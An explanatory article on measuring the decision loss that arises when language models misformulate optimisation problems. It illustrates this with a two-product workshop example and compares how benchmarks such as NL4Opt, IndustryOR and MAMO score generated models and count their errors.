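# Measuring the decision loss caused by errors in optimisation models written by language models

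## What is decision loss, and how does it arise when a language model writes the optimisation model?

In mathematical optimisation, a person writes a decision as a formal problem, and a computer program called a solver finds the best answer. Firms and public bodies use it to schedule work, route vehicles and plan healthcare. Writing the formal problem takes training. *OptiMUS* (AhmadiTeshnizi, Gao and Udell, 2024) cites a survey in which 81% of the users of Gurobi, a commercial solver, had advanced degrees, and presents a system that uses language models to write the problem.

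Decision loss, which much of the literature calls regret, is the gap between the best available result and the result of the plan someone carried out. It can arise when a language model misreads the problem description. The solver then finds the best answer to the wrong problem, and someone may carry that answer out. A furniture workshop with two products shows how this happens.

### The parts of an optimisation model

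An optimisation model, or formulation, consists of decision variables, an objective and constraints. The decision variables are the quantities that the decision-maker controls. The objective is the formula to maximise or minimise, and the constraints are the conditions that any acceptable decision must meet. The fixed numbers in the objective and constraints, such as prices and capacities, are parameters. *NLData2Opt* (Liu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes parameters, whose values come from the data, from variables, whose values are found by solving the problem.

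The workshop makes tables and chairs. A table earns a profit of 40 and a chair earns 30. Each table takes two hours of carpentry and one hour of finishing, and each chair takes one hour of each. The workshop has 100 hours of carpentry and 80 hours of finishing, and it can sell at most 70 chairs. With x for the number of tables and y for the number of chairs, the model is:

```
maximise    40x + 30y
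subject to  2x + y ≤ 100    (carpentry hours)
             x + y ≤ 80     (finishing hours)
                 y ≤ 70     (chairs the workshop can sell)
              x, y ≥ 0
```

A plan is a choice of values for the variables, and it is feasible if it satisfies every constraint. Fifty tables and fifty chairs would earn 3,500, but they would need 150 hours of carpentry, so that plan is infeasible.

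This model is a linear program because its objective and constraints only multiply variables by fixed numbers and add the results. The feasible plans of a linear program form a region with flat sides, and if the region is bounded, at least one corner is a best plan. The workshop's region is bounded and has five corners, and the best is 20 tables and 60 chairs, worth 2,600. This plan uses all the carpentry and finishing hours, so those two constraints are binding. The limit on chairs is not binding, since the workshop could sell ten more.

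An integer program also requires all the variables to take whole values, and a mixed-integer program requires this for only some of them. Tables are sold whole, so a careful modeller would add the requirement here. It does not change the solution in this example, because the best corner already has whole-number values.

Solvers handle problems far too large to check corner by corner. Given a model in the right format, a solver returns a plan and the objective's value for that plan, called the reported value. The label "optimal" applies only to the model the solver received, because the solver has no access to the workshop or to the owner's paragraph describing it.

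### From a description to an action

*OptiMUS* shows how language models usually turn a written description into a plan. The user describes a factory that makes several products from limited materials, machine time and labour. A language model extracts the parameters, objective and constraints from the text, and the system stores the numerical data separately. In further language model calls, a "formulator" writes each constraint and the objective as mathematics, a "programmer" turns the mathematics into Python code that calls Gurobi, and an "evaluator" runs the code and sends errors back for repair. In AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues' example, the output is a revenue of $4,124 and a list of how much of each product to make, which a real factory would then follow.

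The evaluator reacts to code that crashes, but a wrong formulation can run without crashing. AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues single out code that runs and gives a wrong output as especially hard to verify. Sometimes the solver's output shows a sign of the error, such as profit that can grow without limit, which suggests a missing constraint, but often it shows none.

Later systems rely more on the solver. *Strategy-Aware Optimization Modeling with Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes one, SIRL, that rewards a language model during training when the solver's output shows feasibility and optimality. Those signals help against broken code and contradictory constraints, but an optimisation model with the wrong profit can also be feasible and have an optimum. *OR-License* (2026) similarly treats solving a specified problem and formulating the right one as separate tasks for language-model agents that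 carry out whole optimisation projects, so better execution does not correct a wrong formulation.

Such failures are silent, and the person who asked for help often cannot easily notice them. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) gives an example from simulated consultations about school start times. One agent maintained the optimisation model in code, and another played a middle school principal. The first agent proposed letting some schools go without a start time, although every school must have exactly one. The simulated principal could not see the fault and agreed. The agent then wrote code that left one school, McCoppin, out of the constraint that assigns start times.

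Some wrong plans are easy to spot. In a small example from *TACIT* (2026), the optimal plan assembles three machines and produces no motors, because the formulation lacks the constraint that links the two. Anyone on the factory floor would object. But a plan to make fifty tables and no chairs looks odd at most, and a busy owner might well follow it.

### Scoring the plan under the right model

Measuring the damage takes two models. The reference model is the formulation that people accept as correct for the description, and the generated model is the one that the language model writes. Let V be the objective of the reference model and W the objective of the generated model. Let p be the best plan under the reference model and q the plan that the solver returns for the generated model. For a maximisation problem in which q satisfies the real constraints:

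- decision loss = V(p) − V(q)
- value error = |W(q) − V(p)|

V(q), the true value of the plan q, is what the plan earns with the real profits. Decision loss compares two plans under the correct objective. Value error compares the optimal values of two models, so it does not measure what q actually earns. For a minimisation problem, the sign of the decision loss is reversed so that a worse plan still gives a positive number.

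Suppose the language model misreads the profit on a table as 65 but gets everything else right. The constraints are unchanged, so the five corners stay the same, and only the profits calculated at them change.

| Tables | Chairs | True value (table = 40) | Value in the generated model (table = 65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | 2,000 | 3,250 |
| 20 | 60 | 2,600 | 3,100 |
| 10 | 70 | 2,500 | 2,750 |
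| 0 | 70 | 2,100 | 2,100 |

The solver returns a plan of 50 tables and no chairs, with an objective value of 3,250. The workshop can carry out this plan, since it needs exactly 100 hours of carpentry and only 50 of finishing. But each table actually earns 40, so the plan brings in 2,000. The decision loss is 2,600 − 2,000 = 600, or 23% of what the workshop could have earned. The value error is 3,250 − 2,600 = 650, or 25%.

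The owner expected 3,250 and received 2,000, so the shortfall is 1,250, which is the sum of the two measures. No plan could have earned 650 of it, and the bad plan lost the other 600. Without the reference model, the owner cannot tell how much of the shortfall comes from each.

The two percentages in this example are close only by coincidence. Suppose the misread profit were 60. In the generated model, 20 tables with 60 chairs and 50 tables with no chairs would both be worth 3,000, as would every plan on the line between them, and the solver could return any of these. The value error would be 400 whichever plan it returned, but the decision loss would be zero for the first plan and 600 for the second.

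The term "optimality gap" can be misleading in this literature. In operations research it often means how far a plan falls short of the best one, which is a decision loss. *Peering Inside the Black Box* (2025) uses it for the relative difference between the generated model's objective value and the known optimum. This is a value error, and it is 25% for the misreading of 65. The execution score that Liu and colleagues use is one minus the same ratio, with a floor at zero, so the misreading would score 0.75. Both numbers can be calculated without working out what the 50 tables would earn.

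### Where the measure comes from

*Online Learning* (2019) traces the idea of regret to the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1951 compared the best action in a given state of the world with the action actually taken in that state. Savage called the difference "loss" and disliked the word "regret", partly because it suggests that the person who bears the loss must find out about it. The workshop example supports his objection, because the owner learns that the takings are poor but cannot see the loss of 2,600 in the accounts.

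*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) gives the modern definition of an action's regret in a given state, which is the highest welfare any available action would yield in that state minus the welfare the chosen action yields. The decision loss defined above is this regret when the action is a plan and the state is the reference model. Decision theorists mostly use regret to choose under uncertainty, for example by picking the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. Using regret to judge a language model is simpler, because the evaluator already has the reference model and needs only one subtraction.

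The idea of decision loss comes directly from work on "predict, then optimise" problems, in which a statistical model forecasts some parameters and a solver plans with the forecasts. For instance, a delivery firm predicts travel times and then computes routes. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, argued that such forecasts should be judged by the decisions they lead to. Their "smart predict, then optimise" (SPO) loss is the cost of the decision made using the forecast minus the lowest achievable cost, with both costs calculated under the true parameters.

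They illustrate it with two roads between the same two points, whose costs depend on the same observable feature. Ordinary least squares fits a straight line for each road to 20 observations. These lines follow the data closely but cross in the wrong place, so for a range of feature values, the road with the lower predicted cost is actually the costlier one. Lines fitted to the SPO loss match the data very poorly, but they cross in nearly the right place and lead to no wrong choices on the 20 observations.

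When several plans are optimal under the forecast, Elmachtoub and Grigas calculate the loss from the one with the highest true cost. A more generous rule, which used the tied plan with the lowest true cost, would give useless forecasts a good score. For example, if a forecast sets every cost to zero, all plans tie, including the one that is truly best, so the generous rule finds no loss. *Decision-focused predictions via pessimistic bilevel optimization*, by Bucarey, Calderón and colleagues, gives a two-variable example in which the all-zero forecast has an average regret of 0 under the generous rule and 3.5 under the strict one. Under the strict rule, reading the table profit as 60 gives the workshop a decision loss of 600.

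In *Decision-Focused Learning*, a tutorial on this research, Liu (2026) calls the same quantity "decision loss" and lists its mathematical properties. One is that it can never be negative, because the plan being tested is itself feasible and so cannot be better than the best feasible plan.

That argument assumes that the set of feasible plans is fixed and known with certainty, and that only the costs are uncertain. Elmachtoub and Grigas make this assumption, and Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023) report that almost all the work covered in their survey, *Decision-Focused Learning* (which has the same main title as the tutorial), does too. The reason they give is that if the constraints are also uncertain, a forecast can lead to a plan that is infeasible in reality, and the learning problem is then not clearly defined unless some recourse action corrects the plan.

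That protection is lost when a language model writes the optimisation model, because it writes the constraints too. *OptArgus* (2026) catalogues errors in the objective, the decision variables, the translation from mathematics to code, and the step that reads the answer back from the solver. One of these errors is a reversed objective. If the generated model minimises the workshop's profit, the solver correctly returns a plan to make nothing, and the decision loss is the full 2,600. The definition of decision loss applies directly in this case because making nothing is feasible.

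The formula does not work for a plan that breaks a real constraint. For the impossible plan of 50 tables and 50 chairs, it gives 2,600 − 3,500, a loss of minus 900, which would mean the error had made the workshop richer. Such a plan has no true value until someone states a recourse rule, which specifies what the workshop does when the carpentry hours run out.

In predict-then-optimise research, the true costs usually come from records of what happened, whereas a generated model is judged against a formulation that a person, or increasingly another language model, has written and checked. If that reference model had the table profit wrong, a good plan could show a decision loss. The two kinds of error can also occur together. Some tasks in *NLData2Opt* withhold a parameter and supply at least seven past observations instead, so the language model has to forecast the parameter as well as write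 the formulation. A bad plan may then come from a poor forecast, a poor formulation or both, and the decision loss alone does not distinguish between them.

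## What do the benchmarks count as a correct model?

A benchmark for this task has a set of written problems, a reference for each one, and a rule for scoring the generated model against the reference. Some rules compare the generated model with the reference model piece by piece. Others compare only the two models' optimal values, and newer programs try to prove the two models equivalent. The choice of rule matters because researchers use the scores to rank language models and sometimes to train them.

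### Comparing the parts

NL4Opt, the earliest of the common benchmarks, comes from a 2022 competition that Ramamonjison, Yu and colleagues (2023) describe in *NL4Opt Competition*. The organisers wrote 1,101 short word problems, each describing a linear program, and kept 289 for the test. The training problems all concern sales, advertising or investment. Three quarters of the test problems are about production, transport or science instead, so systems had to handle subjects absent from the training problems.

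Competitors could enter two tasks. In one, a system marked the phrases in the text that name a variable, a limit or an objective. In the other, it received the correct marks and wrote out the objective and constraints, each of which the organisers call a declaration. They put the generated and the reference declarations into the same standard layout and checked which ones matched. The score for the whole test set is:

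```
accuracy = 1 − Σ min(FP + FN, D) / Σ D
```

For each problem, D is the number of declarations in the reference model, FP (false positives) is the number of generated declarations that match nothing in the reference model, and FN (false negatives) is the number of reference declarations that match nothing in the generated model. Both sums are over all the test problems.

The furniture workshop has four declarations: the profit formula, the carpentry limit, the finishing limit and the limit on chairs. If a language model writes the profit on a table as 65 instead of 40, the generated profit formula matches nothing, which is one false positive, and the true formula has no match, which is one false negative. The score is 1 − 2/4 = 0.50. A profit of 50 would also score 0.50, as would any other single wrong coefficient, because a declaration either matches or does not.

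Omitting a constraint lowers the score less than writing it incorrectly, because it produces a false negative but no false positive. A language model that omits the carpentry limit scores 0.75, which is higher than if it had written the limit as 101 hours instead of 100. Yet without the limit, the solver would plan 80 tables, which need 160 hours of carpentry, while a limit of 101 would lead to a plan that runs over by one hour.

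The formula also limits the penalty for any one problem. Two wrong declarations in the workshop's model already reduce its score to zero, so a third cannot lower it further.

The organisers' own baseline, a small language model called BART, scored 0.610 on the second task. On the NL4Opt leaderboard, the winning team scored 0.899 and the sixth-placed team 0.634. After the competition, Ramamonjison and colleagues gave ChatGPT the plain problem descriptions, without the marked phrases, and it scored 0.927. Experts checked ChatGPT's output by hand, so its score is not quite comparable with the winner's. ChatGPT's most frequent mistake was a wrong coefficient in a constraint.

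These results are now dated, and the organisers warned that their problems were simpler than real ones. Some later work still matched parts of the models but used a finer score. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that represents both models as graphs and counts the edits needed to turn one into the other. This gives partial credit for resemblance, but the evaluator still doesn't examine the plans the models produce.

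### Comparing the answers

Part-by-part matching can mark a correct model wrong when a problem has several correct formulations. One modeller might plan deliveries with a variable for each road and another with a variable for each complete route. Both models could be right even though hardly any of their declarations match.

Most later benchmarks avoid this difficulty by comparing optimal values. A solver runs the generated model, and the evaluator checks whether the reported value equals the reference answer. The share of problems that pass is the answer accuracy, which some papers call execution accuracy or solving accuracy. Xiao and colleagues trace this method to Chain-of-Experts, a 2024 system in which several language-model "experts" work on one problem.

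"Equals" needs a tolerance because solvers round. The two common rules both limit the value error, and the second divides it by the reference model's optimal value first:

```
absolute:  |W(q) − V(p)| < 0.000001
relative:  |W(q) − V(p)| / |V(p)| < 0.000001
```

*Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective* (2026) uses the absolute rule. *Solver-Informed RL* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses the relative one, taken from the OptMATH benchmark. The tolerance is meant to absorb rounding. For the workshop, the relative rule allows the reported value to differ from 2,600 by about a quarter of a cent. If a language model misread the profit on a table as 40.01, the solver would still return the correct plan, but it would report 2,600.20 and the optimisation model would fail under both rules.

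The absolute rule, as that paper applies it, is more lenient in one respect, because a generated model passes if its value matches with either whole-number or continuous variables. A generated model that doesn't require whole numbers of lorries can therefore pass even if its plan sends out 2.5 lorries.

Three benchmarks in this family appear often. MAMO has 652 easy and 211 complex linear and integer problems, plus a separate set on differential equations, according to *Not All Problems Are Best Modeled as MILP* (2026). IndustryOR has 100 problems from 13 industries. *OptSkills* (2026) describes the problems in OptMATH-Bench as hard, sometimes nonlinear, and much longer than those in NL4Opt or MAMO. Researchers now usually score NL4Opt problems by their optimal values too, so a recent "NL4Opt accuracy" measures something different from the competition's 0.899.

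Xiao and colleagues note that the annotations in IndustryOR give only the optimal value, while MAMO also records the values of the variables. With MAMO, an evaluator can therefore see whether a generated plan differs from the recorded one. The evaluator would also need the reference objective to calculate what a different plan would earn, and the reference constraints to check that the plan is feasible.

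Scores on IndustryOR have risen fast. Chen and colleagues list 21% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 33% for GPT-4. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) puts the best result in the literature at 57%. *ORPilot* (2026), which describes a system built for industrial use, reports 75% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 74% with DeepSeek-Reasoner.

Some systems also use the same comparison in training. Chen and colleagues' SIRL bases part of its reward on whether the solver's value matches the known optimum, so that part of the reward does not penalise errors that the comparison does not detect.

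*Right Answers, Costly Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, September 2026) presents a benchmark that records solving time as well as correctness. It tested 11 language models on 561 tasks, each with a reference program that used an expert modelling technique. For every language model, most programs with the correct optimal value took longer to solve than the reference program. In a problem about moving departments between cities, a program by GPT-5.5 took about 178 times as long. Slow programs are an expense for a large firm, but if they return the best plan, the decision loss is zero.

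### Errors in the reference answers

Answer accuracy is reliable only if the reference answers are correct, and many of them are faulty. Xiao and colleagues asked 11 experts to look for errors in seven benchmarks, and at least three experts confirmed each error. *OptiMind* (2025) reports a separate audit by operations research faculty and doctoral students, who went through each benchmark four times over a month. They found missing data, ambiguous descriptions, confusion over whether variables must be whole numbers, wrong solutions and problems with no feasible plan.

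The table shows these error rates beside the best reported scores. The scores come from Peran and colleagues, except those for IndustryOR and OptMATH. The IndustryOR score comes from *ORPilot*, and the OptMATH score, which dates from 2025, is the highest in Chen and colleagues' comparison. The error rates come from Xiao and colleagues, except the one for OptMATH, which comes from *OptiMind*.

| Benchmark | Best reported answer accuracy | Problems with errors |
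|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt | 97.3% | at least 26.4% |
| MAMO, easy | 96% | at least 8.1% |
| MAMO, complex | 85.8% | at least 23.7% |
| IndustryOR | 75% | at least 54% |
| OptMATH | 32.6% | 41% |

*OptiMind* found errors in 50% of the same IndustryOR test problems, so the high figure probably does not come from one strict audit.

A faulty reference can raise or lower a score, so Peran and colleagues' conclusion that the published scores are "optimistic upper bounds" seems too simple. If the workshop's reference listed the table profit as 65, the reference answer would be 3,250. A correct model would then fail, and a model with the same misreading would pass.

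The scores are hard to interpret, as the NL4Opt row shows. More than a quarter of the problems have errors, so a system could hardly score 97.3% unless it was tested on a corrected set or many of the errors don't affect the reference answer.

Corrected versions of the benchmarks exist, but researchers do not agree on which to use. Xiao and colleagues removed the problems they found faulty. *OptiSkill* (2026) follows their cleaning and tests on 42 problems from IndustryOR, 111 complex problems from MAMO and 213 from NL4Opt. Chen's group mostly repaired problems instead of discarding them. *Beyond Verified Answers* (2026) uses that version, which keeps all 100 IndustryOR problems and 203 of the 211 complex MAMO problems. *OptiMind* documents five remaining faults in the repaired IndustryOR set.

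Both papers that use these sets date from September 2026, so an "IndustryOR accuracy" published that month could refer to 42 problems or to 100. In the set of 42, each problem is worth 2.4 percentage points. In Xiao and colleagues' comparison on cleaned data, the best system scored 42.9% on IndustryOR and plain prompting of GPT-4o scored 38.1%, a lead of two problems on a set of 42. The rise from 33% to 75% over the years is too large to be noise of this kind, but part of it may come from changes to the answers.

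### Proving that two models are equivalent

Even with perfect reference answers, a model can produce the reference value without being equivalent to the reference model. *ORGEval* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that answer accuracy tests a model on one set of numbers, whereas firms often write a model once and reuse it with new data.

Suppose a language model leaves out the workshop's limit of 70 chairs. The solver still returns 20 tables and 60 chairs, with an objective value of 2,600, because the limit was not binding, so the optimisation model passes. But if the workshop can sell only 50 chairs next month, the same model will still return 60.

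Wang and colleagues also object that a problem with no feasible plan has no optimal value to compare, and that a solver may take hours or days to find the optimal value of a hard problem with whole-number variables.

Wang and colleagues count two models as equivalent only if renaming and reordering the variables and constraints turns one exactly into the other. This is stricter than the ideal test, which would show that the best plans of one model correspond to the best plans of the other for every possible set of data. They consider the ideal test too hard to carry out in practice.

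Their program, ORGEval, represents each model as a graph. The workshop's graph has a node for tables, labelled with the profit of 40, one for chairs, labelled 30, and three for the constraints, labelled 100, 80 and 70. A line joins each product to each constraint it appears in and is labelled with the coefficient, such as the two hours of carpentry per table. The two models are equivalent in this sense if their graphs are the same apart from the names and order of the nodes.

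No known method compares all large graphs quickly, so ORGEval uses the Weisfeiler-Lehman test, which repeatedly relabels each node according to its neighbours' labels. Two graphs are different if they end up with different collections of labels, but they may also differ if the collections match. Wang and colleagues prove that a match is conclusive when the nodes that still share a label fall into separate groups of a certain regular form, and ORGEval checks for that form first. The ICML version of the work, *Certified Evaluation for LLMs in Optimization Modeling*, limits the guarantee to problems that pass this check.

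The accompanying benchmark, Bench4Opt, keeps the numbers in a separate file, and the best language model in the ICML version scored 54.82%. That score is hard to relate to the others because the comparison is stricter and, with the data in a file, a language model has less opportunity to misread a number in the text.

ORGEval also rejects some models that most modellers would accept. For example, someone might add a variable s for unused carpentry hours and write 2x + y + s = 100. This changes neither the possible combinations of tables and chairs nor the best plan. Wang and colleagues deliberately count it as a different formulation because, they argue, the extra variable changes the direct meaning of the description.

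*SOVER* (Bhattacharyya and Baranwal, 2026) uses a more forgiving definition. A language model first proposes how the variables and parameters of the two optimisation models correspond. A logic solver called Z3 then searches for a plan that only one model allows, or a pair of allowed plans that the models rank differently. If Z3 proves that neither exists, the two models have the same best plans.

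A change of units passes this test. If a generated model counts the workshop's profit in cents, the solver reports 260,000 and the model fails on answer accuracy, but every plan keeps its rank. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal give an example of the opposite case, much like the missing limit on chairs. Two models of a workshop that makes desks and bookshelves differ only in a sales limit that has no effect at the optimum. They have the same optimal value, but SOVER rejects the pair because one model allows plans that the other forbids.

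SOVER classified 2,173 of 2,178 pairs of linear and integer models correctly. These included 241 of the 243 pairs made by removing a constraint that had no effect at the optimum. An earlier checker, EquivaMap, got 197 of those 243 right. The pairs came from a fixed list of deliberate changes, such as renaming variables or rescaling the objective, and the errors that language models make on their own may be messier.

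The proof also depends on the correspondence that the language model proposed. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal say that an incomplete correspondence makes the check fail, and they warn that a mistake in the correspondence could let a flawed model pass the check. They also expect the logic program to slow sharply on industrial models with thousands of whole-number variables.

Zhu and Xu (2026), in *ModelEquivBench*, give up the single verdict altogether. Their program answers seven separate questions about a pair of models, labelled E0 to E6, and supports each definite answer with evidence that another program can recheck. It can also return "unknown". Applied to the two misread profits, Zhu and Xu's rules give these results:

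| Question | Table profit read as 50 | Table profit read as 65 |
|---|---|---|
| E0: Does the code build a usable model? | yes | yes |
| E1: Do the variables correspond? | yes | yes |
| E2: Are the feasible plans the same? | yes | yes |
| E3: Are they the same once extra variables are set aside? | not applicable | not applicable |
| E4: Do both models rank all plans alike? | no | no |
| E5: Are the optimal values equal? | no | no |
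| E6: Are the best plans the same? | unknown | unknown |

One pair of plans is enough to decide E4 for both misreadings. Making 30 tables actually earns 1,200 and making 45 chairs earns 1,350, but the tables rank higher under either misreading.

E6 is the question that could separate the two columns. If the profit is misread as 50, the best plan is still 20 tables and 60 chairs, but if it is misread as 65, the best plan is 50 tables. The program can confirm that the best plans agree only in special cases, such as when the two objectives are identical, and it cannot certify that they differ. It therefore does not determine, for either misreading, whether the workshop would choose the right plan.

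Zhu and Xu ran their program on optimisation models written by GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5. Each language model received 173 problems from Bench4Opt in two wordings, which makes 346 attempts.

- The code built a usable model in 334 attempts for GPT-5.4, 156 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 196 for Qwen3.5. The prompt required a program that exported a file in a particular format, so these differences partly reflect how well each one followed that instruction.
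- The program settled whether the feasible plans were the same in 114, 45 and 87 attempts respectively. Even for GPT-5.4, that is only a third of the total.
- Among the usable models, 49, 35 and 25 had at least one proven disagreement with the reference, although their code had run without trouble.

The study also bears on the dispute between the other methods. Zhu and Xu's own version of ORGEval's test rejected 25, 8 and 18 models whose feasible plans were provably the same as the reference's. It once accepted a model written from one wording of a problem and rejected the model written from the other wording, although both had the same positive results on every question that applied. Value matching never accepted a model that the program had proved wrong. This is weak evidence for answer accuracy, because so many comparisons ended in "unknown".

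### The same verdict for harmless and costly errors

The three kinds of rule give different results when applied to four errors in the workshop's model, and none of them tracks the decision loss. The equivalence column uses SOVER's definition.

| Error in the generated model | Matching declarations | Optimal value | Equivalence | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table profit read as 50 | 0.50 | fail | fail | 0 |
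| Table profit read as 65 | 0.50 | fail | fail | 600 |
| Limit on chairs left out | 0.75 | pass | fail | 0 |
| Carpentry limit left out | 0.75 | fail | fail | depends on the recourse rule |

If the reference model is right, the decision loss is zero when every declaration matches it, or when a checker proves that the two models have the same best plans. A matching optimal value does not guarantee zero loss, because a wrong model can reach the right number by accident.

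A failure is much less informative under any of the rules, because the verdict does not depend on how much the error costs. Suppose two language models each write 100 workshop models and get ten wrong. In those ten, one language model reads the table profit as 50 and the other reads it as 65. Both have an answer accuracy of 90%, and they also tie on matching declarations and on equivalence. But the first language model's errors cost the workshops nothing, while the second's cost them 6,000.

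## What errors do language models make, and how often?

Which of these two a real language model resembles depends on the errors it makes. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) observe in *ORThought* that most studies report only an overall success rate and few examine where the modelling went wrong. Many benchmarks also lack the full reference formulation needed for this. Yang and colleagues provide the full mathematical formulation, a working program and a verified optimal value for each problem in LogiOR, their benchmark of logistics problems. They also added these annotations to three older benchmarks.

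An evaluator with a full reference formulation can mark elements of a generated model as incorrect, missing or spurious. In the workshop's model, a table profit of 65 counts as incorrect and an omitted limit on chairs counts as missing. A rule requiring at least ten tables would be spurious, because the owner never asked for one.

### Errors in each part of the model

Operations research experts compiled the list of 83 error types in *OptArgus*. Of these, 18 concern the objective, 18 the decision variables, 31 the constraints and 16 the step from mathematics to code. The paper calls all of them hallucinations, though many are mistakes that a human modeller could make too.

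An error in the objective changes which plans count as good. For example, a firm that delivers chilled goods wants its longest route to be as short as possible, to limit overtime and the risk to the goods. The generated model minimises the total distance instead, so the solver may give one driver a very long route if that shortens the total. In another example, a staffing model leaves out the cost of dismissals, so the solver's plan has the firm dismiss and rehire people without counting that cost.

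Constraint errors change which plans are allowed. A language model may turn "exactly two" into "at most two", which allows too much, or it may forbid something the description permits. *SemOPT* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model that forbids too much, from a problem in the IndustryOR benchmark. The firm may deliver late, so demand that it cannot meet in one period carries over to the next. The first generated model required stock to stay at or above zero and had no variable for the backlog, which ruled out late delivery.

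Errors in the variables affect which plans the model can represent. A firm either opens a warehouse or doesn't, so the variable should be 0 or 1. If the generated model also allows values in between, the solver may return a plan that opens 0.4 of a warehouse. Variables can also be too coarse. A model with a single variable for a factory's total output cannot enforce the capacity of each production line.

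Some generated models combine quantities incorrectly. In a model of a data centre's electricity costs, the price per kilowatt-hour must be multiplied by the power and by the length of each period. If a generated model omits the length and the periods last half an hour, the calculated bill is twice what it should be. Similar errors occur with indices, the labels that distinguish one product or period from another. If a model adds the cost of storing the total stock once for every product, it counts that cost ten times for a warehouse with ten products.

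*OptArgus* lists 83 error types, but none is named for misreading a number. The workshop's profit of 65 would probably fall under "coefficient misbinding", although that type is defined as attaching a coefficient to the wrong variable.

Finally, the code may not match the mathematical formulation. The formulation might include the limit of 70 chairs, but the program might never pass it to the solver. The program can also read back the wrong variable, so the solver finds the right plan but the user receives a different one.

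### What the counts show

Ramamonjison and colleagues (2023) ranked ChatGPT's errors on NL4Opt, with wrong constraint coefficients at the top and wrong objective coefficients at the bottom. The ranking is based on few errors, since ChatGPT scored 0.927. It may also partly reflect how many chances there are to make each mistake. The workshop's model, for example, has five coefficients in its constraints and two in its objective.

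*OptArgus* reports a much larger count. Thirteen language models each attempted the same 484 problems, and operations research experts examined all 6,292 outputs. They found errors in 2,084, about a third. An output could have errors in more than one part, so the numbers below add up to more than 2,084.

| Part with an error | Outputs, all 13 models | Outputs, without Qwen3-4b |
|---|---|---|
| Decision variables | 1,126 | 1,032 |
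| Code | 675 | 278 |
| Constraints | 571 | 531 |
| Objective | 92 | 79 |

The last column shows how much one system can affect the total. Qwen3-4b, a small general-purpose language model, made coding errors in 82% of its outputs and accounts for 397 of the 675 such errors. Without it, constraint errors outnumber coding errors.

Variable errors were the most frequent kind for eight of the thirteen systems, including DeepSeek-v3.2, which made them in 14.3% of its outputs and made no coding errors. Constraint errors were the most frequent for three of the four systems trained specifically for optimisation modelling. One of these, ORLM, produced 35 of the 92 objective errors.

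The experts labelled errors only by the four broad parts. They judged that assigning one of 83 types to every error would be slow and that the boundaries between neighbouring types were hard to settle, so it is unknown how many of the 1,126 variable errors were, for instance, a missing whole-number requirement. Types were also hard to identify automatically. On 1,266 outputs in which experts had planted exactly one error, the first guess of the paper's automatic detector was the right part in 77% of cases and the right type in 40%.

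The labels also reveal errors that answer accuracy misses. Across the thirteen systems, 4,788 outputs gave the reference optimal value, but the experts found an error in 580 of them (12%). The share ranged from 1% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 31% for ORLM. SIRL, whose training rewards a matching value, had the highest answer accuracy, at 90.3%, but only 71.9% of its outputs were fully correct. This is consistent with the concern that such training does not correct the errors that answer accuracy misses, but does not prove it, because OptMATH, another specially trained system of the same size, also had a gap between the two measures, of 12 percentage points.

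These figures describe fairly easy problems. The easy part of MAMO supplied 229 of the 484, while IndustryOR and the complex part of MAMO supplied only 46. The study left out GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro because they would have made too few errors on this set to be worth labelling, though it predicts that they will fail on harder problems.

Zhou and colleagues counted the errors that remained after a system had tried to repair its own work. They call an error syntactic if the code crashes or the solver finds no feasible plan, and semantic if the code returns a value for the wrong model without raising an error. In a first test on IndustryOR, semantic errors were more common. Over three rounds of reviewing its own output, the language model corrected 66.7% of the syntactic errors but only 21.4% of the semantic ones.

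Their system, SemOPT, uses GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model, to write formulations. A second model, trained to judge whether a program fits the description, guides a search for better ones. On IndustryOR, ComplexOR and the complex part of MAMO, 40 problems still had wrong answers at the end, and Zhou and colleagues classified them themselves:

- In 9 cases the error arose in the modelling strategy, where the system chooses the variables and the type of model.
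- In 28 it arose in the mathematical model. Of these, 15 were in constraints, 7 in decision variables, 4 in the objective and 2 in parameters.
- In 3 it arose in the code.

Coding errors are few partly because the system repaired programs before the errors were counted. During the search, at least a third of the programs on each benchmark failed at first (47% on ComplexOR), and the system fixed most of them by feeding the error message back to the language model. Before these repairs, coding errors would have made up a far larger share of the count.

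*OR-License* is the only one of these studies to use complete projects and language models from the second half of 2026. Its 31 tasks come from paid consulting work, and the systems could question a simulated client and test their programs before submitting a plan. Operations research experts reviewed the recorded runs of eleven language models and traced each confirmed error to its origin. They used eight categories, including separate ones for fixed constraints, changes from one period to the next, and what is uncertain or known when the decision is made.

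The mix of errors differs widely between language models. Fixed constraints account for 42.7% of Claude Opus 5's errors. For Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3, about 70% of errors concern either the objective or the treatment of uncertainty. Coding and delivery form the largest category for only two of the eleven language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Hy3, at about 33% each. Coding errors have therefore not disappeared as language models have improved, but most of the eleven now make more errors in some other part of the work.

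### Why the shares cannot be combined

The studies disagree about which part of an optimisation model is wrong most often, and much of the disagreement comes from how they count errors. Averaging their results into one ranking would therefore be misleading.

| Study | Systems | What counts as one case | Most frequent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt | ChatGPT | one error | coefficients in constraints |
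| *OptArgus* | 13 language models, many of them small | an output with at least one error in that part | decision variables |
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-4.1 Nano with search and repair | a problem still wrong after repair | constraints |
| *OR-License* | 11 language models from 2026 | one error traced to its origin | differs by system |

Suppose a language model writes three separate wrong constraints and then makes one coding mistake. *OR-License* would count all four errors, so constraints would make up 75% of them. *OptArgus* would record one label for constraints and one for code, so constraints would make up half. Zhou and colleagues assign each failed problem to a single stage, presumably the mathematical model here, so the coding mistake would not be counted.

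The categories also differ between taxonomies. The error of forbidding late deliveries involves a missing variable and a wrong constraint, so it could go under either heading in *OptArgus*. In *OR-License* it would fit the category for changes between periods, which the other taxonomies do not treat as a main group. The NL4Opt competition scored only objectives and constraints, so a missing whole-number requirement could not lower a score. That alone could explain why errors in variables rank first in one ranking and are absent from the other.

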